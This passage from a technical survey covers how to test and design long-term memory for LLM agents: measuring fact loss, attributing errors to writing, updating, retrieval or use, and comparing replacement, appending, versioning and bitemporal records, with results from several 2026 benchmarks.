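Long and colleagues attribute most failures to systems not using evidence that was available. In their test, a separate search found the session containing the answer for 279 of 300 questions, and Mem0 had answered 234 of those 279 incorrectly. But the search ran on the original sessions, not on Mem0's own store, so the test would have counted a fact as available even if Mem0 had overwritten it.

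In *PERMA*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well assistants apply a user's preferences. They placed tasks at three kinds of point in the history: before the user had revealed any relevant preference, right after the last relevant session, and at the end, after sessions on other subjects. The tasks at the beginning control for guessing, since any success there comes from general knowledge or luck. On tasks about a single topic, every memory system's accuracy fell between the last relevant session and the end.

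A second test in PERMA found less change. The researchers asked questions at ten positions in the history, using the same 141 questions at every position from 60% onward. Between that point and the end, plain retrieval went from 74.3% to 73.8%, MemOS from 77.9% to 79.4% and Mem0 from 67.9% to 65.3%. One question is worth about 0.7 points, so each change amounts to a few questions at most. Forgetting may have been slight in these short histories of about 34,000 tokens, or it may have happened before the 60% point.

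PERMA also contradicts the ranking from LifeDialBench. On multiple-choice questions about a single topic, MemOS scored 81.1%, plain retrieval 70.2% and Mem0 68.6%. This could be because PERMA's users reveal their preferences a little at a time, and a summary can bring the pieces together, whereas many LifeDialBench questions depend on one detail.

The baselines also retrieved different amounts of text. PERMA's plain retrieval returned ten single exchanges, about 930 tokens in total, while LifeDialBench's returned up to twenty whole conversations. When the PERMA researchers doubled the number of results on tasks that covered several topics, plain retrieval improved and most of the memory systems got worse. One of the PERMA researchers, Zhiyu Li, was also the lead author of the paper that introduced MemOS. Given these differences, a builder should test a store on questions like those its users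 will ask, and let the baseline retrieve a reasonable amount of text.

### A worked example with 100 facts

Suppose a tester plants 100 facts in a long history of conversations, each mentioned only once. The tester runs two stores through the history, one that rewrites its notes and one that uses plain retrieval. For each fact, the tester asks a question on arrival, repeats it immediately on the same frozen store, and asks it again 200 conversations later. The results are invented:

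| | Rewriting store | Plain retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Right on arrival | 80 | 85 |
| Of those, wrong on the immediate repeat | 8 | 8 |
| Of those, wrong 200 conversations later | 24 | 15 |
| Loss rate | 30% | 18% |
| Loss rate after subtracting noise | 20% | 8% |

The rewriting store lost 24 of 80 facts, or 30%. But 8 of the 80 answers also went wrong on the immediate repeat, when the store had not changed, so those errors are noise from the search, the answering model or the judge. Subtracting them leaves a loss of 16 facts, or 20%.

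Plain retrieval failed to recall 7 facts (8%) beyond what noise would explain, even though it had erased nothing. The gap of about 12 percentage points between the two stores roughly estimates the extra harm from rewriting. It could understate how many facts rewriting destroyed, because a rewritten store is usually shorter and easier to search.

The tester should compare the results for each fact as well as the totals, because the totals can hide some losses. Suppose the rewriting store answers 80 of 100 questions correctly when the facts arrive and 60 later. The total falls by 20, but if 4 of those 60 questions were answered wrong at first, 24 answers went from right to wrong.

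A test with a hundred facts can reveal a large loss but can't distinguish between two memory stores with similar loss rates. If 80 of the facts are recalled correctly on arrival and 30% of those are later lost, the 95% margin of error on the loss rate is about ten percentage points either way. Halving that margin takes four times as many facts. Grading adds further uncertainty. In MemTrace, two judging models gave different verdicts on 6 of 24 answers about how a fact had changed.

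Repeating a question on one frozen store also misses a larger source of variation, because a model may write different notes from the same history. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with five random seeds for ten systems. Scores had a standard deviation of 1.3 to 2.0 points without the unrelated sessions and 1.8 to 2.7 points with them. On average, the unrelated sessions lowered Mem0's score from 39.2% to 35.8%, but with one seed it rose from 38.6% to 39.1%. A tester who had run only that seed would have concluded that the extra input did no harm.

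### What the extra runs cost

Snapshots reduce the number of updates needed to examine the store after each of 100 conversations from 5,050 (1 + 2 + ... + 100) to 100, because the tester doesn't have to rebuild the store from the beginning each time. In StreamMemBench, plain retrieval stored about 8 kilobytes per five-minute segment. At that rate, saving a full copy after each of 1,000 segments would take about 4 gigabytes of disk space. Saving only the changes would take much less.

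The 100-fact test needs 300 answers per store, and a judge has to mark each one. Testing at four later ages instead of one raises this to 600, and running the whole test five times raises it to 3,000. Published tests can be much larger. MemTrace needed 200,453 marked answers for 13 systems. Zheng and colleagues say they tested only a few models because online evaluation takes so much computation.

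For stores that rewrite their notes, building the memory usually takes longer than answering questions. In MedMemoryBench, some systems took more than five times as long as the retrieval baselines to build their memories, while answering times were similar. Once a store exists, asking more questions at more ages therefore adds relatively little time, whereas another independent run must repeat every update. A tester with limited time or computing power can start with many facts and several ages in one run, and save the repeat runs for the two or three stores still under consideration.

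## Finding the stage that lost the fact

A loss rate measures how many answers went from right to wrong, but it doesn't identify which stage needs repair. To find that stage, a tester can replace one stage's output with the correct output, leave the rest of the system unchanged, and check whether the answer becomes right.

### Replacing one stage at a time

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgingBench, which tests ten memory systems on invented histories, each with 50 sessions and about 122,000 tokens. The researchers planted facts in the first eight sessions, such as the user's library membership number. Later sessions contained similar facts about other people, such as an uncle's membership number. At ten points between sessions 8 and 50, they froze each system's memory and asked questions whose answers were names or numbers, so a program could mark them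 without a judging model. A strong model with the whole history in its prompt answered 99% correctly.

To locate the errors, the researchers repeated the questions under three conditions:

| Condition | What the model reads | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Whatever the system's own search returns | Acc1 |
| Perfect retrieval | Every stored item that contains the answer or a competing value | Acc2 |
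| Perfect writing and retrieval | The original messages that contain the answer or a competing value | Acc3 |

The competing values stay in all three conditions, so the model still has to work out which membership number is the user's.

In one history, the user said her budget app was PennyTrack and that it worked with ZephyrBank. Much later she mentioned Alex's app, CoinWatch, which worked with StarlingBank. When asked at session 50 which bank her own app worked with, six of the seven systems in this part of the study answered StarlingBank. Three of the six, including the plain retrieval baseline, answered correctly once they had perfect retrieval. The other three, Mem0 and two systems that keep summaries, answered correctly only when given the original messages, so the error was in the memories they had stored.

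Looking only for the word "ZephyrBank" could easily have led to the wrong diagnosis for two of these errors. The baseline's search returned the message about ZephyrBank but missed the messages showing that CoinWatch was Alex's, and the message about StarlingBank began with "It integrates with", as if it were about the user's own app. A word search of Mem0's store would have counted the fact as kept because of the note "Asked where ZephyrBank is based", but nothing in the store connected that bank to PennyTrack.

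### Calculating the error at each stage

The three scores give three error rates:

use error = 1 − Acc3

write error = Acc3 − Acc2

retrieval error = Acc2 − Acc1

They add up to 1 − Acc1, the share of questions that the system gets wrong in normal operation.

Write error mixes facts that never entered the store with facts that later updates destroyed. To separate them, a tester can also run the perfect-retrieval condition as each fact arrives, using the snapshots from the online procedure. Suppose a system scores 0.50 in normal operation at the end of a history, 0.62 with perfect retrieval and 0.95 with the original messages. With perfect retrieval on arrival, it scored 0.85. These scores are invented, but the calculation is the same for real ones:

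| Stage | Calculation | Share of questions lost |
|---|---|---|
| First writing | 0.95 − 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Later updates | 0.85 − 0.62 | 0.23 |
| Retrieval | 0.62 − 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Use | 1 − 0.95 | 0.05 |

The builder of this system should start with the update rules. Better search could gain at most 0.12, because of the retention ceiling.

This split assumes that Acc3 is the same on arrival as at the end. If it had been 0.98 on arrival, first writing would account for 0.13 of the loss and later updates for 0.20. In AgingBench the assumption nearly held. With GPT-6-luna reading the original messages, use error was 0.00 to 0.01 at session 8 and 0.02 to 0.03 at session 50, although competing facts had accumulated. A weaker model might handle them less well, so it is safer to measure Acc3 at both times. This takes little work because the condition doesn't involve the store.

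The 0.23 is also a net figure, because some lost facts may have returned to the store when the user mentioned them again.

### Where the calculation can mislead

The formulas work only if no replacement lowers accuracy. Perfect retrieval, for example, can lower it by giving the model many competing items that the ordinary search would have missed. Acc2 then falls below Acc1, and the retrieval error is negative. When a result's 95% interval lies entirely below zero, Zhu and colleagues report it as a "diagnostic anomaly" rather than an error rate. They also check the test itself by running it on plain retrieval, which stores every message unaltered and so should have zero write error.

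The measured use error is probably too low, because the perfect conditions give the model clean evidence. In a further condition, the researchers mixed the original messages into the text the model had seen in normal operation. At session 50, this raised use error for Mem0 from 0.02 to 0.20, while use error for plain retrieval stayed at 0.02. Mem0's notes apparently made it harder for the model to recognise the right answer, even when the text contained it.

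Some systems put their whole memory in the prompt, so they have no search step to replace with perfect retrieval. For these, the researchers checked whether the correct answer appeared in the memory text whenever the system answered wrongly. They counted the mistake as a retrieval error if the correct answer was there and as a write error otherwise. This check and the perfect-retrieval condition both match exact names and numbers, so for facts that a store may reword, a person or a model has to find the relevant items.

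### Four kinds of decline

AgingBench distinguishes four ways a memory gets worse. Compression is the loss of facts as the system writes and rewrites its notes, measured by the share of facts missing from the store at session 50. Interference occurs when similar facts crowd out the right one, and is measured by the fall in accuracy on facts still in the store. Revision errors are answers that give an outdated value. Maintenance losses follow an operation on the system itself, such as replacing the model that writes the notes.

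These are the results for the first three with GPT-6-luna, averaged over 18 histories:

| System | Facts missing | Fall in accuracy on stored facts | Outdated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 0% | 37 points | 54% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 0% | 27 points | 59% |
| A-Mem | 0% | 36 points | 74% |
| MemoryOS | 0% | 22 points | 85% |
| LightMem | 1% | 23 points | 52% |
| SimpleMem | 0% | 11 points | 9% |
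| Mem0 | 8% | 18 points | 35% |
| Self-managed notebook | 9% | 3 points | 6% |
| Rolling summary | 56% | 21 points | 13% |
| Summary plus latest session | 97% | 17 points | 4% |

The two summary systems lost most of the facts, while the stores that keep everything lost none but often gave outdated answers. The summary system that kept the latest session word for word did best on changed facts but forgot nearly everything that never changed. A builder who tested only memory for unchanged facts, or only memory for changed ones, could easily pick the wrong system.

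The pattern has exceptions. SimpleMem did well on all three measures. With the older GPT-4o-mini, the rolling summary did badly at both tasks, with 88% of facts missing and 56% of answers outdated. The last column also makes systems that lose facts look better than they are, because an answer of "unknown" doesn't count as outdated.

Both tests were severe. Each changing fact had 24 versions within 50 sessions, and most users change gyms or nutritionists far less often. The summaries were limited to about 2% of the length of the history they covered, while the notebook had no such limit, so the gap between them reflects the space available as well as the rewriting method. The Mem0 version tested, 1.0.11, still updated and deleted records.

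Following one fact through the checkpoints can show more specifically why it was lost. A user said in session 4 that she was loyal to the cosmetics brand VelvetEssence. By session 30, the rolling summary had grown so much that this line was 93% of the way through it. Over the next five sessions, every new summary exceeded the word limit, and the system cut between 159 and 630 words from the end of each. The brand disappeared during those sessions, so the likely fix is to change how the system shortens summaries.

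GPT-4o-mini lost the same fact from its notebook in a different way. It first recorded VelvetEssence as a "store", and from session 12 it answered questions about cosmetics with a neighbour's favourite brand. After session 24, a single update deleted 86 notes and left five.

### When a stronger model helps

A stronger model improves only the work that the system gives it. These are the shares of planted facts that each system recalled at session 50:

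| System | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-6-luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | 8% | 94% | 97% |
| Self-managed notebook | 19% | 87% | 92% |
| Plain retrieval | 58% | 62% | 69% |
| Summary plus latest session | 7% | 2% | 8% |

In the notebook system, the model decides what to write, edit and delete, so a better model improved nearly everything. In plain retrieval, the model only searches and reads. A better model can phrase queries better, but the index still determines which messages come back. The summary system performed badly with all three models, probably because of its tight word limit.

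At session 30, Zhu and colleagues also replaced the model that maintained the store, but kept the same model for answering questions. They compared the facts still stored at session 50 with those in an otherwise identical run without the replacement. When GPT-6-luna replaced GPT-4o-mini in maintaining a notebook, the notebook kept 21 percentage points more of its facts. With the opposite replacement, it kept 18 points fewer. Results varied a lot between histories, but the systems that search a store of messages or extracted facts changed by three points at most.

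Switching to a newer model can also cause a memory system to lose facts. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over the summary-plus-latest-session memory from Haiku 4.5, the share of stored facts lost was 64 points higher than when Haiku 4.5 kept running it. Haiku 5.5 had also lost far more facts when it ran this system from the start. Anyone upgrading the model behind a memory that rewrites itself should therefore take a snapshot of the memory first and repeat the recall test afterwards.

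### Few signs in the answers

Users may not notice these losses. With plain retrieval, GPT-4o-mini rarely declined to answer as competing facts accumulated and increasingly gave another person's value. The prompt encouraged this by restricting answers to a name or a number.

The researchers therefore also tried requests that depended on a fact without asking for it, such as "draft an email to my current nutritionist". Accuracy fell further. Most of the failed replies looked complete but left a placeholder for the name, omitted it or used someone else's. The assistant asked the user for the missing information in only a minority of the failures.

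The same loss can also produce different replies in different systems. After the rolling summary lost the cosmetics brand, the model usually replied that it didn't have the information. The notebook system confidently named a roommate's favourite brand instead. Counting "I don't know" replies would have caught the first loss but missed the second, so a builder needs to plant some facts and check the system's answers against them.

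### Stuck on an error, or missing the source

When an agent repeats a mistake after a user points it out, it may still have the right information but keep relying on its earlier conclusion. Or the memory store may have kept the conclusion and discarded the information behind it. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) tests which of these happened.

In one of the test problems, a user buys 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, which comes to $46. A planted statement gives the pens subtotal as $27, so the model gets a total of $55. After further conversation, the user says this subtotal is wrong but doesn't give the right one. The score is the share of cases in which the model then reaches $46.

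With the whole conversation in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B recovered from its error in 79% of cases after one turn and 50% after eight. When told only that something was wrong, it recovered in 42% of cases after one turn and 4% after eight. The prices were in the prompt throughout, so the failures came from the model persisting in its error rather than from lost information.

Kwon then started a new session in which the model had only a short note about the old one. When the note gave only the wrong total, the model never recovered, even if filler made the note at least as long as one listing the purchases. When the note listed the purchases, the model recovered in 99% of cases. Grok 4.3, a much stronger model, recovered in 0% of cases with the total and 100% with the list. A tester facing a repeated error can put the original text back and repeat the correction. If the agent then recovers,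 the problem was the missing text. If the text was in the prompt all along, a more specific correction may be enough.

The paper's subtitle calls a lossy memory "worse than an empty one". To test this, Kwon compared the note containing the wrong total with a blank note. Neither allowed the model to work out the right answer, so the best it could do was say so. These are the shares of cases in which each model gave a wrong total:

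| Model | Note with the wrong total | Blank note |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93% | 54% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 86% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 57% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |

The lossy note was worse for four models and made no difference for the other four. The claim also applies only to notes that contain a wrong conclusion. A note that kept the correct total but dropped the prices would have been more useful than a blank one.

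Other experiments in the paper give mixed support. When models had to fill in a number, even the four cautious ones repeated the wrong total in 72% to 100% of cases. But most models also made up a number when the note was blank, so the lossy note mainly changed which wrong answer they gave. When Llama 3.1 8B made its own arithmetic errors instead of receiving planted ones, it declined to answer in all ten cases. In a customer-service test, some weak models took wrong actions even with an empty memory, so the lossy memory wasn't clearly worse.

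The strongest support comes from notes that a model wrote itself. Llama 3.1 8B summarised conversations of about 25 turns in which an easily overlooked rule, such as an exemption, determined an amount of money. As the space for the summary shrank, the share of errors that GPT-4o-mini could correct fell from 46% to zero. It repeated the wrong amount in up to 39% of cases, but always declined to answer when the memory was empty. In the shopping problems, the same model had never given a wrong total when it was allowed to decline, so a model's caution on one task is poor evidence of its caution on another.

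A lossy memory can therefore be worse than an empty one if it contains an unsupported wrong conclusion and the model tends to answer even when it lacks enough information. Builders can reduce this risk by including an option such as "not enough information" in every form or tool the agent uses.

Incomplete notes cause a subtler error. In all 96 cases where a list of purchases was too long for the note and some items were dropped, Claude Opus 4.8 added up the remaining items and presented the result as the total. When the note also recorded how many items the original list contained, Opus pointed out the gap or declined to give a total in 94 of 96 cases. The program that writes the note can catch the problem earlier by calculating the answer from both the note and the full source and comparing the results. This check flagged all 456 incomplete notes, but it works only for answers that a program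 can calculate.

### Comparing versions of the store

A tester can look for losses without questioning the agent, by comparing successive snapshots of its memory and listing the facts that disappear. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *An LLM-powered Agent Framework for Heterogeneous Evacuation Behavior Modeling*, which simulated people fleeing an attacker in a public square. Each simulated person had a memory of up to 1,200 characters. A model rewrote this memory as events unfolded, and anything it left out was lost.

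After each simulation, a program split every version of the memory into sentences and matched them with those in the version before. It measured how similar two sentences were by the pairs of adjacent characters they contained:

similarity = (character pairs in both sentences) / (character pairs in either sentence)

Reworded versions of the same fact scored between 0.43 and 0.60, and different facts scored between 0.00 and 0.11, so the program treated two sentences as the same fact if they scored at least 0.40. If a fact had no match in the next version of the memory, the program added it to the list of forgotten facts and recorded when it vanished. One simulated person's memory went through eight versions and ended with six current facts and 18 forgotten ones.

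The method takes little compute and finds losses that no test question covers, but it would need adjusting for a store of personal facts. "Retreat budget is $8,000" and "Retreat budget is $6,000" share 17 of 21 character pairs, a similarity of 0.81, so the program would treat the second as a revision of the first and wouldn't list the $8,000 as forgotten. A builder who cares about old values would need to compare names, numbers and dates separately.

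Rewording can cause false alarms. "User is allergic to nuts" and "Nuts make her ill" score only 0.27, so the program would report the allergy as lost. A model could compare meanings instead, but that would take more compute. Either way, someone has to decide which missing facts matter, because many may be duplicates or no longer apply.

### Checking the retrieved text

*Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a check called target recall to test whether the agent receives a fact when it needs it, which comparing snapshots can't show. A judging model is given what the user originally said, the later request, an explanation of how the two are connected, and the retrieved text, but not the agent's answer. It judges only whether the retrieved text contains the needed fact.

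The InMind benchmark has 125 tasks in which the right response to a request depends on a stored fact that doesn't resemble the request. In one, a user with a tree-nut allergy asks for a macaron recipe, and macarons contain almond flour. Six memory systems, each tested with two kinds of embedding, recalled the facts in 76% to 100% of cases when asked directly, but they retrieved the needed fact for only 0.8% to 12% of the indirect requests. GPT-5-mini, which wrote the answers, handled 84% of the requests correctly when the researchers put the fact in its prompt, so most of the failures came from retrieval.

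Judging only the answers would have hidden much of this. With one version of plain retrieval, the needed fact reached the model in 1 of 125 tasks, but another judge found the right warning or advice in 27 of the answers. A model that knows macarons contain almonds can warn about the almonds without knowing that this user is allergic to them.

An expert checked 100 of the target-recall judgments and agreed with 97. In the other three, the judge had marked a missing fact as present. When the true rate is close to zero, a few such mistakes can noticeably inflate the measured rate, so the real figures may be even lower. Because the tester must know which fact the agent needed, the check suits planted facts and reported failures better than routine monitoring of conversations.

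## Recording a changed fact: replace it, add to it or keep versions

When new information contradicts a stored fact, a memory store can replace the old record, add the new one beside it, or keep both as versions and mark the old one as superseded. The choice affects which questions an agent can answer later and whether anyone can undo a mistaken update.

### An address that changes

Suppose a user sends an assistant these messages:

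1. 5 January: "I moved to Oak Street today."
2. 20 March: "I forgot to say that I moved to Elm Road on 1 March."
3. 10 May: "Please send the parcel to Pine Avenue."
4. 2 June: "I've never lived on Pine Avenue. That's my sister's address."

On 10 May the model mistakes the delivery address for a new home and records it as one.

Replacement keeps a single record with the current address. As long as the updates are right, the search can't return an old address and the model doesn't have to choose between several. From 20 March to 10 May, this store returns the right address in one short line. Then the mistaken update overwrites Elm Road with Pine Avenue. Message 4 says only that Pine Avenue is wrong, so the system can delete that address but can't restore Elm Road.

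Appending keeps every entry. The system doesn't have to judge whether a new fact conflicts with an old one when it arrives, so it can't get that judgment wrong. Appending is also faster. Mem0 reports that extraction took roughly half as long after it stopped reconciling new facts with old ones. But the search has to find all the relevant entries, and the model has to infer that message 4 cancels the Pine Avenue entry.

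Versioning keeps every value and records its status, so Oak Street is marked as superseded, Pine Avenue as wrong and Elm Road as current. The agent normally gets only the current value, as with replacement, but it can retrieve the others. When message 4 arrives, the system can reopen the version that Pine Avenue replaced. But for every update, the system has to find the right record to close.

Here is how the three stores would handle four questions on 1 July, if the versioned store dates each version only by when it arrived:

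| Question | Right answer | Replacement | Appending | Versioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where does she live now? | Elm Road | No address left | Answerable | Elm Road, if the system can reopen a version |
| Where did she live on 10 March? | Elm Road | No record | Answerable | Oak Street, which is wrong |
| How often has she moved after 5 January? | Once | No record | Answerable | Once, if Pine Avenue counts as an error |
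| Which address was on record on 10 March? | Oak Street | No record | Answerable if entries have arrival dates | Oak Street |

"Answerable" means that the information is there, not that a model will use it correctly.

### Two clocks

The versioned store gives the wrong address for 10 March because it closed the Oak Street record on 20 March, when the news arrived, although the user had moved on 1 March. A bitemporal record avoids this error by storing both the period when a fact was true (valid time) and the period when the database had it on record (transaction time). Databases have long used this method, and Graphiti follows it by storing four timestamps per fact. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (Niksarli and Baheti, 2026) describes another implementation.

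The address history would produce these rows:

| Address | True from | True until | On record from | On record until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Street | 5 January | – | 5 January | 20 March |
| Oak Street | 5 January | 1 March | 20 March | – |
| Elm Road | 1 March | – | 20 March | 10 May |
| Elm Road | 1 March | 10 May | 10 May | 2 June |
| Pine Avenue | 10 May | – | 10 May | 2 June |
| Elm Road | 1 March | – | 2 June | – |

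A dash means that the row has no end date. The system never edits a row's information about the world. When that information changes, the system enters an end date for the row's time on record and adds a corrected row.

Each lookup needs two dates, one for when the fact was true and one for when it was on record. To find where the user lived on 10 March according to the system's records on 1 July, a query selects the row that was true on 10 March and on record on 1 July. Only the last row fits, so the answer is Elm Road. To find which address the system would have given on 10 March, the query uses 10 March for both dates. Only the first row fits, so the answer is Oak Street. *post-graph-rag* (2026) points out that this second kind of lookup lets a company explain a past decision. For example, it would show why a parcel went to Oak Street nine days after the user had moved out.

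With these rows, a system can also tell outdated facts from errors, a use that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) mentions. Oak Street has a row with an end date because she used to live there, while Pine Avenue has no row because she never did.

When a fact changes, the system needs to correctly record both when the old version was replaced and when it stopped being true. The update step Niksarli and Baheti describe records only the first. Their agent's tool for searching the past filters only by when a fact was true, so a search for the user's address in April could return both Oak Street and Elm Road.

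There is little evidence yet on whether a second clock makes answers more accurate. Niksarli and Baheti tested their date filter on eight LongMemEval questions about dates, and found the answer three times with the filter and five times without it. Eight questions are too few to draw a conclusion.

### When old records do more harm than good

Appending helps only if the agent can handle the old entries. In AgingBench, plain retrieval kept every message and still gave outdated values for about half of the changed facts. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which an append-only memory did worse than no memory. After a reversal in the facts, it scored 21.0%, compared with 30.9% for an agent without memory and 95.0% for TEPA, the paper's own versioned store.

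The test was narrower than these figures suggest. A program chose tools for a stream of 160 tasks, in four phases of 40, without using a language model. The researchers repeated this with 50 random seeds. In the third phase, the tool that had worked stopped working and a different one became correct. The program wasn't told about the change, so it could learn of it only by failing. The researchers also gave each memory a ready-made label showing which records concerned the same kind of task.

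Replacement also scored 21.0%. It stored only successful experiences, so the old tool stayed in memory until the program happened to succeed with another one. The result therefore supports withdrawing a memory that keeps failing, even before there is a replacement, but it doesn't support choosing replacement over appending.

TEPA does this by counting how often new evidence supports a memory (s) and contradicts it (f):

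score = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA withdraws a memory whose score falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. A tool with ten successes would need 25 failures to fall that far, so to act sooner, TEPA also withdraws a memory that has succeeded in fewer than 34% of its recent uses, once there are at least three such uses. Withdrawn memories go to an archive.

Outside the reversal phase, appending did slightly better than TEPA. TEPA led by 74 points in the reversal phase, which would have given it an 18.5-point lead over all four phases if the two methods had tied in the other three. Its actual overall lead was 16.7 points.

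Other tests in the paper gave different results:

| Test | Appending | Replacement | TEPA | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool after the reversal | 21.0% | 21.0% | 95.0% | 30.9% |
| Following preferences after a reversal | 13.8% | – | 87.2% | 83.7% |
| Facts stated outright, 6,000 tokens | 58.3% | 89.0% | 89.0% | – |
| Facts stated outright, 262,000 tokens | 35.0% | – | 0.0% | – |

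When the input states each new fact directly, simple replacement does as well as TEPA, and both beat appending. In the much longer stream, appending did best by a wide margin, although that test had at most 100 questions. Over the whole preference test, TEPA scored only 0.2 points higher than using no memory, so that test shows harm from outdated preferences but no benefit from remembering preferences.

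TEPA also depends on accurate labels. When the researchers corrupted 20% of them, its score after the reversal fell from 95.0% to 77.7%. A real agent has to infer from ordinary language which records concern the same thing.

### Undoing a mistaken update

*Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) tested the Pine Avenue problem directly. In each of 140 cases, a memory store received an object's location, then a wrong update, then a message that said the update was wrong without repeating the original location.

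P-Mem, a versioned store, links each value to the one it replaced. When it receives a retraction, it follows the link back and restores the earlier value. It recovered the right location in every case. With the old versions switched off, it recovered none, because the location appeared nowhere else in the store. A search over the original text recovered 97.9% of locations when the retraction came immediately and 92.0% when 32 unrelated events came first.

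Graphiti kept the original location in every store as an expired edge, but its answers never went back to that location after a retraction, because no operation reopens an expired edge. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote the answers for all the systems, and a stronger model might have worked out the location if the search had returned the expired edge. A builder who keeps old versions should still test whether the system restores the correct one after a retraction.

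### Settling a conflict on arrival or when a question comes

Replacement and versioning settle on a current value when information arrives. Appending leaves this to the model that answers the question. To compare the two approaches, Qin and Lu moved an object up to eight times, mixed in moves of four other objects, and asked where the first object was. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Moves | P-Mem | Ten best matches, unordered | Ten best matches, numbered by arrival | The object's own history, in order |
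|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 72.9% | 97.9% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 42.9% | 80.0% | 98.6% |
| 8 | 100% | 25.0% | 64.3% | 94.3% |

The search nearly always found the right moves, but the small model couldn't put them in order. A 35-billion-parameter model did little better with the unordered text, scoring 33.6% after eight moves.

A builder can get some of the benefit of versioning by dating appended entries and sorting the search results. In another test, with streams of 455 to 18,332 stated facts, accuracy on questions about a single fact was 90% to 94% with a sorted, numbered list and 88% to 95% with P-Mem. P-Mem did better on questions that combine several changed facts, such as where a person's current employer has its head office. On the shortest stream, accuracy on these questions was 41% with P-Mem and 14% with the sorted list. On the longest, it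 was 11% and 8%, too close to tell apart with 100 questions.

When two reports conflict, it is sometimes best to store both until there is evidence for one of them. Qin and Lu gave memory stores two conflicting reports of an object's location, with no sign of which was right, and later the result of a check that showed the true location. P-Mem recorded the two reports as an open conflict, and 97.9% of its answers after the check were correct. With the original text, the model detected the conflict 96.4% of the time, but only 57.1% of its answers after the check were correct. A store that always keeps the latest value would have given one confident answer before the check, with an even chance of being wrong.

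"Newest wins" is therefore too simple a rule. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes a change over time, such as the move to Elm Road, from a correction, such as the message about Pine Avenue. Two facts can also both be true in different contexts, such as the addresses of someone's weekday flat and family home. Some conflicts are only implied, as in a test from *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) where a user says they are vegetarian and later mentions eating meat. This could mean a changed diet or a single exception.

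*TOKI* (Wang, 2026) lists four rules that existing systems use to resolve conflicting claims: accept the latest claim, accept the better-supported one, wait for confirmation, or apply a policy for that type of fact. Under the third rule, a system might ask a clinician to confirm a change of medication. Wang argues that a system that uses a model to choose between claims must log the result, because the model may produce a different result if run on the same conflict again.

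### Weaker results on natural conversation

P-Mem's perfect scores came from short, explicit updates. Qin and Lu also ran it on 78 LongMemEval questions about facts that changed during ordinary conversation:

| What the answering model read | Correct | Outdated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 69.2% | 24.1% |
| Original messages, with the older of two conflicting ones removed | 65.4% | 9.3% |
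| Current values written by a 4-billion-parameter model | 52.6% | 33.3% |
| Current values written by a 35-billion-parameter model | 61.5% | 20.4% |
| The same, with looser matching of records | 57.7% | 13.0% |

With the smaller model, deciding each fact's current value as messages arrived led to fewer correct answers and more outdated ones than reading the original messages. People often mention a change in passing. In one history, an amount rose from $350,000 to $400,000 in an aside about looking forward to owning a home, and the smaller model recorded neither figure.

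The larger model recorded both but often filed the same kind of fact under different names. Its 20,141 facts ended up in 18,050 separate records, so most updates were not in the same record as the value they should have replaced. Looser matching joined more of them but also made some wrong merges.

Removing superseded messages produced the lowest rate of outdated answers. The paper calls this method graph-guided, but its appendix shows that the system decides what to remove when a question is asked. A model compares pairs of retrieved messages with different dates, and the system drops the older message if the two give different values for the same thing. The result therefore supports keeping the original messages and checking for conflicts when a question is asked, rather than resolving them when new messages arrive.

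This check can also remove too much. For a question such as how many films the user has watched, the answer depends on every mention, but later mentions look like updates to earlier ones. When the check was applied to all 500 LongMemEval questions, accuracy on those that combine several values fell from 29.3% to 15.2%.

Versioning can cause the same kind of mistake. In *TASK Memory* (2026), a rule that matched memories only by their lookup key wrongly retired 47% of the memories in a collection about a single subject. In one configuration of that system, marking old values raised accuracy on revised facts from 33.3% to 79.3% for Qwen3-8B but lowered it from 70.0% to 59.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

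### Old answers that return through the agent's notes

An agent that saves its own answers can undermine a correction. Suppose that before 20 March the assistant mentions Oak Street in six replies and saves each reply as a memory. When the user reports her move, the store holds seven entries for Oak Street, all from a single message, and one for Elm Road. Marking the original entry as superseded leaves the six copies active.

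In *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested four memory systems on 190 questions, planting an old claim for each question. In one condition, the agent retrieved the claim six times. In another, it also saved a derived note after each retrieval. The agent then received the same verified correction in both conditions. With retrieval alone, the old answer never came back and accuracy was 98.4%. With the saved notes, the old answer came back in 19.5% to 23.2% of cases, depending on the system, and accuracy fell to between 64.2% and 68.4%. The old notes stayed about as prominent in the search results over 30 further queries, even though the agent had stopped saving new ones.

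The researchers' remedy keeps everything in storage but limits what reaches the model. It shows at most one note from each original source, hides notes that a verified correction contradicts, and tells the model to prefer verified facts. Averaged over histories with and without the saved copies, the remedy raised accuracy from 82.5% to 92.0% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Hiding old notes without emphasising the verified answer lowered accuracy to 63.7%. When the correction was missing or unreliable, the full remedy cut accuracy from 37.8% to 21.2%, so a system should withhold old evidence only when it has a reliable correction to replace it.

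The old claims were planted, and the benchmark supplied the labels showing which notes shared a source. The study therefore doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use, or how well a system could trace its own notes. Saving a source link with every derived note is an easy precaution.

### Facts that depend on the changed one

When the user moves to Elm Road, her commute and her nearest pharmacy may change too. Closing the old address record doesn't update the records of either.

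*MEME* (2026) tests this with 100 invented histories of about 35,000 tokens each. Some contain a rule, such as which medicine to switch to if a health condition changes. The condition later changes, and the system has to apply the rule. In other cases no rule supplies the new value, so the system should answer that the value is uncertain. A system got credit only if it had also answered correctly before the change. Six memory systems averaged 3% on applying the rule and 2% on recognizing that the value was uncertain.

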